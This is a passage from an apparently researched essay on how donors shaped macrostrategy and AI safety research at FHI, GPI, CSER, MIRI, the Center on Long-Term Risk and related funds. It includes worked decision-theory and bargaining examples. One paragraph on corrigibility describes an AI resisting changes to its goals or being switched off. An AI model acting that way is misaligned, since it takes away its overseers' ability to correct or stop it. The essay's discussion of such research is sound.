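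The grant's published terms were narrower. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes awards for AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity staff, and FHI's AI governance team. Macrostrategy, which FHI had been founded to study, was not among the largest parts. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) adds that £6 million was committed up front and the rest was for recruiting staff. FHI could decide what its new researchers studied within these programmes, but it had much less freedom to move money between them.

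Open Philanthropy made eight grants to FHI, worth $20.4 million in total. Only one, for $2 million, was labelled general support. Three grants totalling $5.6 million went to doctoral students and the training programme, which also received a share of the 2018 award. Many of these people chose their own questions, so the grants were probably less restrictive than their labels suggest.

FHI's managers also strongly influenced the research, in ways that grant records would not show. They offered contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, extended 30 per cent of them. Researchers whose ideas did not impress the leadership usually had to leave, whatever the donors thought.

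### Did large donors turn FHI towards AI?

FHI became famous for its work on AI, and much of its later money came from people who had made fortunes in technology. The AI work mostly came before that money. Bostrom began a book about existential risks in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. FHI circulated an early manuscript at its first AI conference in January 2011, and hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The AI chapter became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI won its share of the Musk-funded grants in 2015 and received its first large grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

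The main funders while Bostrom was writing the book were the Martin School and, later, Amlin. The School's second round of funding covered "future transformative technologies", which would include AI, but by then he had been working on the book for two years. FHI had also counted AI among the dangers from early on, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI spoke about it at an FHI conference in 2008.

The influence of small donors is harder to rule out. One private donor added £225,000 to the Martin School's funding for future technology, and FHI ran an AI safety initiative named after Alexander Tamas. Some early supporters may have wanted research on AI, and FHI may have hoped that more of it would attract other donors. But the sums were modest, and nothing in Sandberg's or Ough's history suggests that a donor asked for the book.

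The large grants had a clearer effect on how FHI divided its work after 2016. Open Philanthropy's general support in 2017 helped pay for an AI governance programme, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe launched that year and which grew into FHI's largest team. Open Philanthropy had also given FHI a small biosecurity grant in 2016, and biosecurity became another of FHI's main subjects. Bostrom and his colleagues already cared about both subjects, but they could not have hired so many people to study them without a donor who shared their concerns. The search for crucial considerations did not grow as much.

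### Money that FHI could not spend

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and a donor willing to pay for more. But the university employed the staff, and every appointment had to go through the Faculty of Philosophy, which had few administrators. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. It sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation, but the staff shrank as contracts ended, and by June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size.

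Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent as a result. Open Philanthropy had promised up to £13.4 million, part of it conditional on successful hiring. When it last updated the grant record, in January 2021, it had committed $12.25 million (£9.4 million at about $1.30 to the pound), so roughly £4 million still depended on FHI hiring people. Some of the committed money may also have gone unused.

Besides the freeze, FHI had difficulty receiving money that donors had offered. Its administrators once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after both the donor and the university had approved it. In the first months of COVID-19, FHI researchers ran a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to forecast later waves worldwide, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to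 accept, partly because it would have paid for programmers outside Oxford, and the expansion never happened. A list of grants would omit this offer and so could understate donors' interest in FHI's work.

FHI and its supporters tried to get around the problem. In 2021 the AI governance team left Oxford to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. That November, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through a charity called Effective Ventures instead of through the university. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy, the donor behind the largest gift in the faculty's history, also asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough, whose article appeared in a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, that the request was badly received. The faculty still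 did not let FHI spend the gift freely.

Oxford has said little in public about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to speak to Ough. Bostrom said the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

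Independent accounts support part of the university's case. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, used private email accounts, and once left the faculty paying a monthly bill for a visitor's SIM card. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the training programme, resigned in August 2021, he criticised Bostrom in a letter for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Each failing was small, but the faculty that housed FHI had few administrators to deal with them, even as FHI grew larger than the faculty itself.

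Bostrom's reputation became another problem in January 2023, when he published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. He says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him, and the freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public.

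Despite the bitterness between the parties, both accounts say that the faculty lacked the staff to run FHI. The number of donor-funded researchers had grown much faster than the administration supporting them. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Two centres in Cambridge

Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, Tallinn's donation set up the centre. He helped to create the institution whose agenda he was paying for, whereas James Martin had supported an agenda that Bostrom brought to him.

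Tallinn's money paid for little research at first. CSER announced that two further donors, Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, an investment fund manager, would pay for workshops, publicity, fundraising and grant applications. One application, to the European Research Council for "A New Science of Existential Risk", ranked highly but failed in the final round. The centre's first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, three years after it was founded.

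This early money seems to have helped CSER find other funders. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported research described in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, and CSER thanks many others in *Fundraising Success*, including the Blavatnik, Grantham and Hauser-Raspe foundations, the Isaac Newton Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn's own fund, SFF, had given the centre a little over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. That is far too little to pay the fourteen full-time staff CSER reports for a year, so most of the money for salaries must have come from elsewhere.

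CSER also studies a broader set of dangers than FHI did in its last years, including environmental ones. Support from the Grantham Foundation, which is devoted to protecting the environment, may have encouraged that work, but it is just as likely that CSER went to Grantham because it already had researchers on the subject. Because CSER has many medium-sized funders, it can lose interest in a topic or lose a donor without having to close.

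Price also led the second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. The Leverhulme Trust, an old British charity endowed from a soap fortune, gave it £10 million, more than twice what FHI had received from its three main kinds of funder in its first ten years. The trust had no connection to the technology industry or to effective altruism. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* describes a decade of research on the long-term effects of AI.

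The Leverhulme grant shows that by about 2015 an established British funder was willing to pay generously for research on the distant effects of AI. Tallinn may deserve some of the credit, since CSER had given Price a base from which to apply. The success of *Superintelligence* probably helped too. But the new centre covered more than macrostrategy. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* says that it would study both the short and the long term, and the centre's researchers later won a Templeton grant to study how different cultures imagine AI. People who depend on established research funders may have to combine macrostrategy with subjects that more academics recognise.

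### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's second macrostrategy institute, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), was in the same faculty but had a better relationship with the university. It opened in January 2018 to study how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics. According to the EA Forum, its initial funding was £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a pledge of another £2 million from two private philanthropists. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* says GPI would use the grant to hire three researchers and two administrators, rent a bigger office, invite visitors and hold seminars.

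Open Philanthropy gave GPI $17.6 million in six sets of grants up to October 2023, nearly as much as it gave FHI. According to the grant titles, all of GPI's money was for general support, compared with a tenth of FHI's. GPI could use this freedom without annoying its faculty because its researchers wanted to publish in the journals that other philosophers and economists read. Ough calls GPI less eccentric than FHI and easier for academics to understand. FHI's troubles therefore did not arise simply because Oxford disliked the subject or its main donor.

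The Global Priorities Institute's publications are an unusually good test of whether a donor's money made researchers agree with the donor. Open Philanthropy was paying to reduce existential risk, and members of the institute argued in print that the usual case for doing so was overstated. The institute's publication list includes David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and his *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

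His central point in the second paper needs only a little algebra. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth $v$, and that the chance of extinction in each century is always $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Suppose people now reduce this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The expected value rises by exactly $fv$. Even abolishing this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century, because humanity faces the old risk again in the next one. The value is still astronomical if the danger will fall to almost nothing after our time, so those who rely on astronomical values have to argue that it will. If Thorstad is right, this weakens Bostrom's argument that even a small reduction in risk outweighs a very long delay.

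Such papers are good evidence that GPI's researchers felt able to disagree with their main funder, but weaker evidence that the funder had no effect on the research. Thorstad criticized the donors' views, but he was still working on questions that interested them and that someone with a traditional philosophy post might never have written about. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for an academic debate about the value of the distant future, but did not control which side people took.

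GPI also did some work on decision theory. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by William MacAskill and four colleagues, argues that an altruist who thinks causal decision theory is probably right, but gives evidential decision theory some chance, should usually follow the evidential theory. If the universe contains many people who reason as she does, her choice is evidence of what all of them will do, so her decision has far higher stakes under the evidential theory. The paper appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, though MacAskill is the only one of its five authors marked as staff on GPI's list.

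GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its farewell page gives no reason. Open Philanthropy had funded its operational costs through both Effective Ventures and Oxford, and made the last of these grants 21 months before the closure. Grants often cover several years and GPI had other donors, so the dates do not show that it ran out of money. By the time GPI closed, Open Philanthropy had given about $38 million to two Oxford institutes that no longer exist. They left behind books, papers and the careers they started, but apparently no permanent posts.

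### Where the work is done now

Macrostrategy is now spread across universities and small independent organisations. Toby Ord, a former senior researcher at FHI, works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, so the school Martin funded still employs part of the group he first supported. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Others went to AI companies, think tanks and government.

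Forethought is among the best-known independent groups. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave £278,488 in April 2023 to the Forethought Foundation, which promoted academic research on global priorities. That grant and the $200,000 from Manifund's regranters would not fund a research group for long, so Forethought almost certainly has larger donors missing from those two records.

Bostrom, the field's best-known researcher, now works through his own organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, whose donors do not readily appear in public grant records. At Oxford, the university announced its large gifts, and a colleague eventually published the institute's accounts in a footnote. A small private organisation does not have to do either, and Bostrom's funding is now harder to trace than it was when he started.

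An independent charity can hire a programmer without a philosophy faculty's approval, so it avoids the problem that closed FHI. But the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust give most of their money to universities and similar institutions. A macrostrategy group that leaves a university is therefore much less likely to get support from such funders, and has to rely more on the few rich donors who already fund the subject.

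## Decision theory outside universities: MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk

MIRI has been an independent charity from the start. It could hire without a philosophy faculty's approval, but it had little hope of research council funding and relied on gifts from individuals and foundations. Since 2000 it has tried to build a safe AI, warned the public about unsafe ones, done mathematics, and finally turned to policy. Its main donors also changed, and comparing the dates helps show which changes in its agenda the money could have caused.

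### The founders, Peter Thiel and the turn to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs who supplied the first money. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2001 it began developing a programming language for this purpose, which it cancelled in 2003. In those years Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality. MIRI's lists of contributors name only donors who wished to be recognised. The Atkinses are not on them, so the lists don't show the size of their founding gifts.

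The institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000. In 2006 he, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference about machines overtaking human intelligence. He opened the second one with a party for about 100 people at his house, described in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's lifetime gifts at $1,627,000, or about $180,000 a year if spread over 2006 to 2014. That would have mattered a great deal to a small charity, but by 2014 MIRI was spending nearly $900,000 a year and had to find most of it elsewhere. By then Jaan Tallinn was also a supporter.

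Around 2013 the institute took its present name, sold the Summit, cut back its public outreach and began to concentrate on mathematics. Timelines Wiki credits Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, with making the organisation more professional and improving its relations with donors. There is no sign that a donor asked for the shift to mathematics. But Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, had published a long critique of the institute in 2012, and the institute had good reason to produce work that outsiders could check if it hoped for money from effective altruists.

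Thiel disliked the result. In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed on the blog New Savanna in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalled that the institute had wanted faster progress with a little care. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and the group had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to something "Luddite", and he took a despairing post by Yudkowsky in April 2022 as confirmation. In September 2025 he told a lecture audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings reported in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*.

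MIRI's records fit Thiel's timeline. A November 2021 version of its *Top Contributors* page lists the Thiel Foundation as a past supporter, meaning it had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Thiel's memory of what he had paid for is less reliable. The institute published guidelines on "Friendly AI" in 2001, years before the matching offer, and in the same talk Thiel remembered people calling the technology dangerous even then. He may have noticed the warnings less while the institute was also running an optimistic conference. Thiel was the institute's best-known donor, but he did not get the agenda he wanted, and losing his money did not make the institute change course.

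### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers found in 2016

Open Philanthropy began funding MIRI in 2016, after reviewing its research. It published the review at length because other donors also found the work hard to judge. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, since the grant would pay for more people like them. This also excluded older work on which Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have collaborated. The sample was therefore better suited to deciding whether MIRI should expand than to judging all its work since 2013.

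Four of the five items concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. The other item concerned reflective reasoning, in which a computer system reasons about computations like its own.

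The most important of the five was a result on "logical induction", which MIRI had not yet written up. The method treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. The method sets prices each day so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If shares in an easily recognised kind of statement stayed at 90 cents when only half of those statements turned out to be true, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them, so the method has to correct the price. One consequence is that it can come to assign high probabilities to a series of provable statements long before anyone finds the proofs.

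This work was related to decision theory but was not itself decision theory. In functional decision theory, the player facing her twin asks what would happen if the reasoning they share led to cooperation or to defection. It is a mathematical fact which one the reasoning leads to, so one of her two suppositions is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Logical induction can give her a probability for each choice before she finishes the calculation. It does not determine what would follow from the choice she won't make, which is the harder part of the theory.

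Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, though its counts for the individual papers add up to only seven. Logical induction had no outside reviewer because MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey heard a presentation and wrote their own reviews. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safe AI. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day.

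The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on reflective reasoning was an exception, since its one outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Reviewers disagreed about one of the papers on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy wrote that the output as a whole was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

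The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This objection is stronger ten years later, because all the leading AI systems are built with deep learning. Some advisers nevertheless thought a version of the research could be very valuable if done well. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

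The judgement about progress was based on five pieces of work in logic, so it provides very little evidence about MIRI's progress in decision theory. The judgement about relevance, however, covered the whole agenda, including decision theory.

MIRI had predicted before the review that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, their reaction is weak evidence. Suppose that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if there had been substantial progress and 95 per cent of the time if there had not. Someone who started at even odds should then lower the chance of substantial progress only to

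$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.95}\approx 0.46$$

But a group making no progress could make the same prediction and see it come true. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the difficulty and said it saw no compelling option beyond what it was already doing, such as having long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but instead gave $500,000 for one year. Much of its case for giving anything had little to do with the five papers. MIRI had written in depth about how to give machines human values as early as 2001, when very few others did, and had helped other researchers and organisations get started. Its pessimism about standard methods added variety to the field. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something for that.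 But it also complained that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the problem or reluctant to work on it. It thought there was a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude.

MIRI sent written comments on the reviews, but drafted them after Open Philanthropy had made its decision. Publicly, it carried on with its work, and in its appeal to donors that October it listed the finished logical induction paper first and the grant below it. It described the grant as money for expanding its research, with a strong chance of renewal. The fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 people, making it MIRI's second-biggest up to then. It fell about $160,000 short of its target, but donations in November and December made up the difference. Some donors may have given less because of the review, but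 it did not lead donors in general to withdraw their support.

### Why the grants grew anyway

Open Philanthropy had warned that it would probably stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. In October 2017, a year ahead of its planned reassessment, it promised $3.75 million over three years.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the grant. An outstanding machine learning researcher, whom it did not name, had written a very positive review of the logical induction work. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It said that it was still sceptical on balance, given its advisers' opinions, but was more confident than before that the research had a "nontrivial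 chance" of being extremely valuable. A funder who thinks this way can rationally pay for work that it expects to fail, because a 5 per cent chance of a result worth 100 has a higher expected value than an even chance of one worth 5.

So the harsh verdict delayed MIRI's expansion by about a year rather than preventing it. The episode also shows how much one reader can matter in a field with so few qualified judges. The favourable reviewer only had to make the research look like a better gamble, even if the other advisers remained unconvinced.

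The grant also gave other donors some power. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of any organisation's funding, and the $1.25 million a year was half of a cautious estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere, so MIRI could have lost it if smaller donors had lost interest.

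In 2019 Open Philanthropy began leaving the size of its MIRI grants to the combined judgements of a group called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. That year's grant was $2.65 million over two years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy says that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The committee also set the 2020 grant, $7.7 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy again referred readers to its earlier reasoning. Neither page contains a new technical assessment. There would also have been less to assess, because in 2018 MIRI had begun keeping most new results private by default for fear that they might help people build dangerous systems.

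The committee seems to have backed MIRI's people and general outlook more than any set of papers. Including the remaining half of the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy's support came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) estimated at roughly 60 per cent of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. That share is above Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half, and the annual amount is nearly nine times the 2016 grant.

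Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI were for general support, and not all of the money went to agent foundations. From 2017 MIRI put much of its effort into a separate, mostly secret research programme, which it said in late 2020 had largely failed. MIRI's income figures would therefore overstate how much Open Philanthropy spent on logical uncertainty and decision theory.

The origin of part of the 2020 grant is unclear as well. Ben Delo, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to supply $1.46 million of it through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then decided against the partnership, and MIRI says only that "other funders" covered the sum. Good Ventures' entry for the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, still shows $6.24 million, which is the total minus Delo's share.

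### Cryptocurrency and MIRI's largest donor

The table shows lifetime gifts to MIRI in millions of dollars, taken from its contributor lists of November 2021 and April 2026. A dash means the list has no entry under that name.

| Donor | By November 2021 | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 14.76 | 15.93 |
| Vitalik Buterin | 5.41 | 5.41 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 3.37 |
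| Jaan Tallinn, directly | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| Thiel Foundation | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Jed McCaleb | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Open Philanthropy's four general grants, plus $150,000 for a retraining programme, come within $2,000 of its total for 2021, so the list looks accurate for that donor. That total rose by only $1.17 million over the next four and a half years. Tallinn gave more than his line shows, because he has been SFF's main source of money. His line and SFF's add up to $5 million, most of it recorded after 2021.

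The lists omit anonymous donors, one of whom is probably MIRI's largest donor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000, ordered from largest total to smallest but without amounts. It leaves out a few that qualify, including SFF. "An anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor" who gave in 2018 and 2021 is first, ahead of Open Philanthropy. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million in 2021, which is close to Open Philanthropy's lifetime total. If that was the same person, a modest gift in 2018 would be enough to pass it.

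Gifts from people who grew rich on cryptocurrency became important to MIRI in 2017, when the price of Ethereum's currency soared. The 2021 gift, Buterin's donations and those of McCaleb, who developed two other cryptocurrencies, total about $21.8 million. That is more than Open Philanthropy has given MIRI, even excluding the anonymous gifts of 2017 and 2018. These donors could give large sums quickly because their holdings had multiplied in value and they did not need approval from a panel of computer scientists. Their gifts also made MIRI's income depend on the cryptocurrency market, which is unrelated to the quality of its research.

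Another anonymous Ethereum investor appeared on the list in 2026, between Buterin and Tallinn. If MIRI also ranks anonymous donors by the amount they gave, this person has given between $1.6 million and $5.4 million. MIRI's latest published audit covers 2024, so the gift does not yet appear in its published accounts.

### Did other donors keep agent foundations alive?

In 2016, MIRI clearly had enough money to continue its research without Open Philanthropy, the field's richest funder. It expected to spend $1.8–2 million that year and to receive $1.6–2 million from other sources, and it had at least $2.4 million in reserve. Even at the worst end of those estimates, a gap of $400,000 a year, the reserve would have lasted six years. A complete refusal by Open Philanthropy would have kept the team small, but the existing researchers could have continued working on the same problems.

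The question is harder to answer for the years after 2017, because Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's research but also provided a large part of its funding. It gave MIRI $14.8 million in five years, attached few conditions to most of the money, and never tried to end the research. When those large grants ended, MIRI could continue because cryptocurrency donors had by then given it enough to support a small group of mathematicians for years.

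In 2023 Yudkowsky publicly called for a halt to advanced AI development, and Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive. In 2024 the institute made policy and public communication its priorities and started a team to study technical questions of governance. MIRI had been the main home of agent foundations research, but its researchers in that field nevertheless left that year to continue independently. MIRI's leaders had concluded that this research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerous system. Their decision not to keep the team followed from that forecast rather than from a loss of income, though they might have kept it if a donor had insisted on it and paid.

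MIRI's new agenda fits Tallinn's published priorities for SFF, which, as Manifund summarises them, include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Yudkowsky had been warning about the same danger for two decades, and Tallinn had been giving to MIRI since long before it worked on policy. This history is at least as consistent with long-standing agreement between donor and institute as with pressure from one on the other.

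### Who pays for agent foundations in 2026

The agenda now depends on small grants to people and groups outside MIRI's old team structure. The largest identifiable sum is SFF's $2.3 million in 2026, most of it from Moskovitz. Part of that money funds a programme that MIRI hosts under Sam Eisenstat, one of its former agent foundations researchers.

The field is so small that individual funding decisions matter. SFF recommended a grant to John Wentworth, an independent researcher known for his work on how different minds might come to use the same concepts. It withdrew the recommendation on 3 October 2026, saying it had learned of public statements of his that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He kept an earlier, faster grant that SFF had already paid. The stated reason concerned his conduct, not his mathematics, but the withdrawal took one of the better-known theorists off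 a very short list.

The Corrigibility Research Fund is smaller still. An AI system is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or switch it off without resistance. Corrigibility is hard to define mathematically because a machine that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid changes to that goal. The fund's first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each, and the fund has paid another $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Some applicants may have had weak proposals, but a success rate below 8 per cent suggests that many people want to do this research and cannot find funding.

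The fund was due to move its second round to Lightcone Commons, whose fifteen evaluators include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who once worked on MIRI's agent foundations team. After years of seeking donations, they now advise donors on where to give. They know decision theory well and may judge it more favorably than Open Philanthropy's advisers did, but Yudkowsky and Soares lead an institute that gave up work on it to focus on policy. Lightcone Commons had published no list of grants by 1 November, so the evaluators' effect on the research agenda is still unknown.

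Theorists can also seek academic and public funding. Iliad has run conferences on the mathematics of alignment since 2024, covering agent foundations and neighbouring fields such as learning theory. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million, supports research in subjects including game theory and computational complexity. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI. At Carnegie Mellon University, Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab studies how agents should choose when others can predict or copy them. Grant databases understate how much of this work is done, because salaried university theorists may need donors only for students and visitors, and some people do the work in their spare time.

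### From preventing suffering to decision theory

The Center on Long-Term Risk reached many of the same problems from a different starting point. Its founders mainly wanted to prevent extreme suffering, and they asked how advanced technology might make suffering vastly more common. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who has also given MIRI $26,010, helped found the center in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, and it took its present name in 2020.

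This moral view changes which dangers matter most. Bostrom thinks extinction is terrible chiefly because it prevents an enormous number of good lives, but someone who cares above all about suffering would much prefer an empty galaxy to one full of misery. Researchers at the centre call the dangers of such vast suffering s-risks, short for suffering risks. An AI that killed everyone and then filled space with harmless machinery would be a catastrophe, but it might not be an s-risk.

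One way to get an s-risk is through conflict. A powerful agent that wants something from another can threaten to bring about whatever the other most hates. If the target hates suffering, the threat may be to create it, and if the target refuses, the agent may carry the threat out to protect its reputation. Intelligence alone does not remove the problem. Suppose two AI systems must share some resources, and each can bind itself in advance to fight unless it gets most of them. If neither does so, each receives 1. If only one does, it receives 3 and the other loses 1. If both do, they fight and each loses 10. Let $q$ be the chance that a system binds itself. In the balanced solution each system does equally well either way:

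$$-10q+3(1-q) = -q+(1-q)$$

This gives $q=2/11$, so both bind themselves with probability $(2/11)^2$, about 3 per cent. In that case they fight a ruinous war, although neither has reasoned incorrectly. In 2020 Jesse Clifton, then a researcher at the centre, set out a research agenda for making such outcomes less likely. It covers credible commitments, peaceful bargaining and the foundations of rational choice.

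One proposed remedy for blackmail is for an AI to adopt a "surrogate goal", caring as much about avoiding some harmless event as about avoiding what its owner fears. A blackmailer would then gain just as much by threatening the harmless event, and nobody would suffer if bargaining failed. The change is difficult to design because it must leave the blackmailer no worse off. Otherwise the blackmailer has a reason to ignore the surrogate and threaten the original goal. Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer later generalized the idea, with players instructing their representatives to play a different game that is sure to leave everyone at least as well off.

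Oesterheld also wrote, in 2017, the institute's best-known work on cooperation without communication. He began with the case of the twins. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many distant agents who reason much as we do but have other values. We can never contact them. Yet if I decide to give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they are giving some weight to mine. Let $c$ be what my own values lose when I cooperate, and $b$ what they gain when a distant counterpart does. Under evidential decision theory I should cooperate if

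$$b\,[P(\text{they cooperate}\mid \text{I do})-P(\text{they cooperate}\mid \text{I don't})] > c$$

With $b=3$ and $c=1$, my choice has to change the probability by more than a third. With a great many counterparts, the correlation with each can be much weaker because the gains add up. A causal decision theorist rejects the argument because her choice has no effect on anyone so far away. Even someone who accepts it has to guess what the distant agents value, and a bad guess may waste the effort. Oesterheld also co-authored *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which brought the idea that acts here can be evidence about acts elsewhere from a small donor-funded institute into a leading philosophy journal.

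People with unusual values are unlikely to get their way by force, so a theory that makes compromise rational is very useful to them. The founders' motive came from their own ethics, and nothing suggests that a donor chose it for them.

Open Philanthropy had some influence on how this community wrote. In 2019 it gave $1 million to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the institute's parent organisation. That year Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, who had led its 2016 investigation of MIRI, worked with the foundation on guidelines for discussing the long-term future. The guidelines encouraged people with pessimistic views to stress moral uncertainty and cooperation with others, and to anticipate misunderstandings. There were good reasons for this apart from the money, since a careless argument that an empty universe is better than a bad one can sound like an argument for violence. But a small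 organisation was deciding how to express its views in public with an employee of a major funder, and readers of its later papers cannot tell what an author left out.

### A Swiss funder and the Cooperative AI Foundation

Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, also funds work on the centre's ideas and shares much of their history. Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Vollmer and Althaus had both worked at the Effective Altruism Foundation, and Althaus had co-written an early introduction to s-risks. Researchers helped to set up this grantmaker, so it is a mistake to ask whether it captured them, as if the donor had come first.

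In 2021 it promised $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The charity grew out of a paper by Allan Dafoe, who had started FHI's governance programme, and several colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind. It funds academics who study negotiation, trust and common resources, and publicly justifies this work by the general benefits of cooperation. Researchers can accept its grants without taking a position on whether preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

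This may be the most effective way a donor in this part of the field has found to spread a research topic. Agent foundations needed recruits who accepted MIRI's unusual picture of the problem, whereas cooperative AI could draw on game theorists and machine learning researchers who already had methods, journals and students. The drawback is that these researchers may choose the parts of the subject that interest their colleagues, such as traffic or simple games between trained agents, rather than blackmail between superintelligent machines. DeepMind's researchers were also training agents to play such games several years before the $15 million, so some of the papers that acknowledge the foundation would have appeared without its money.

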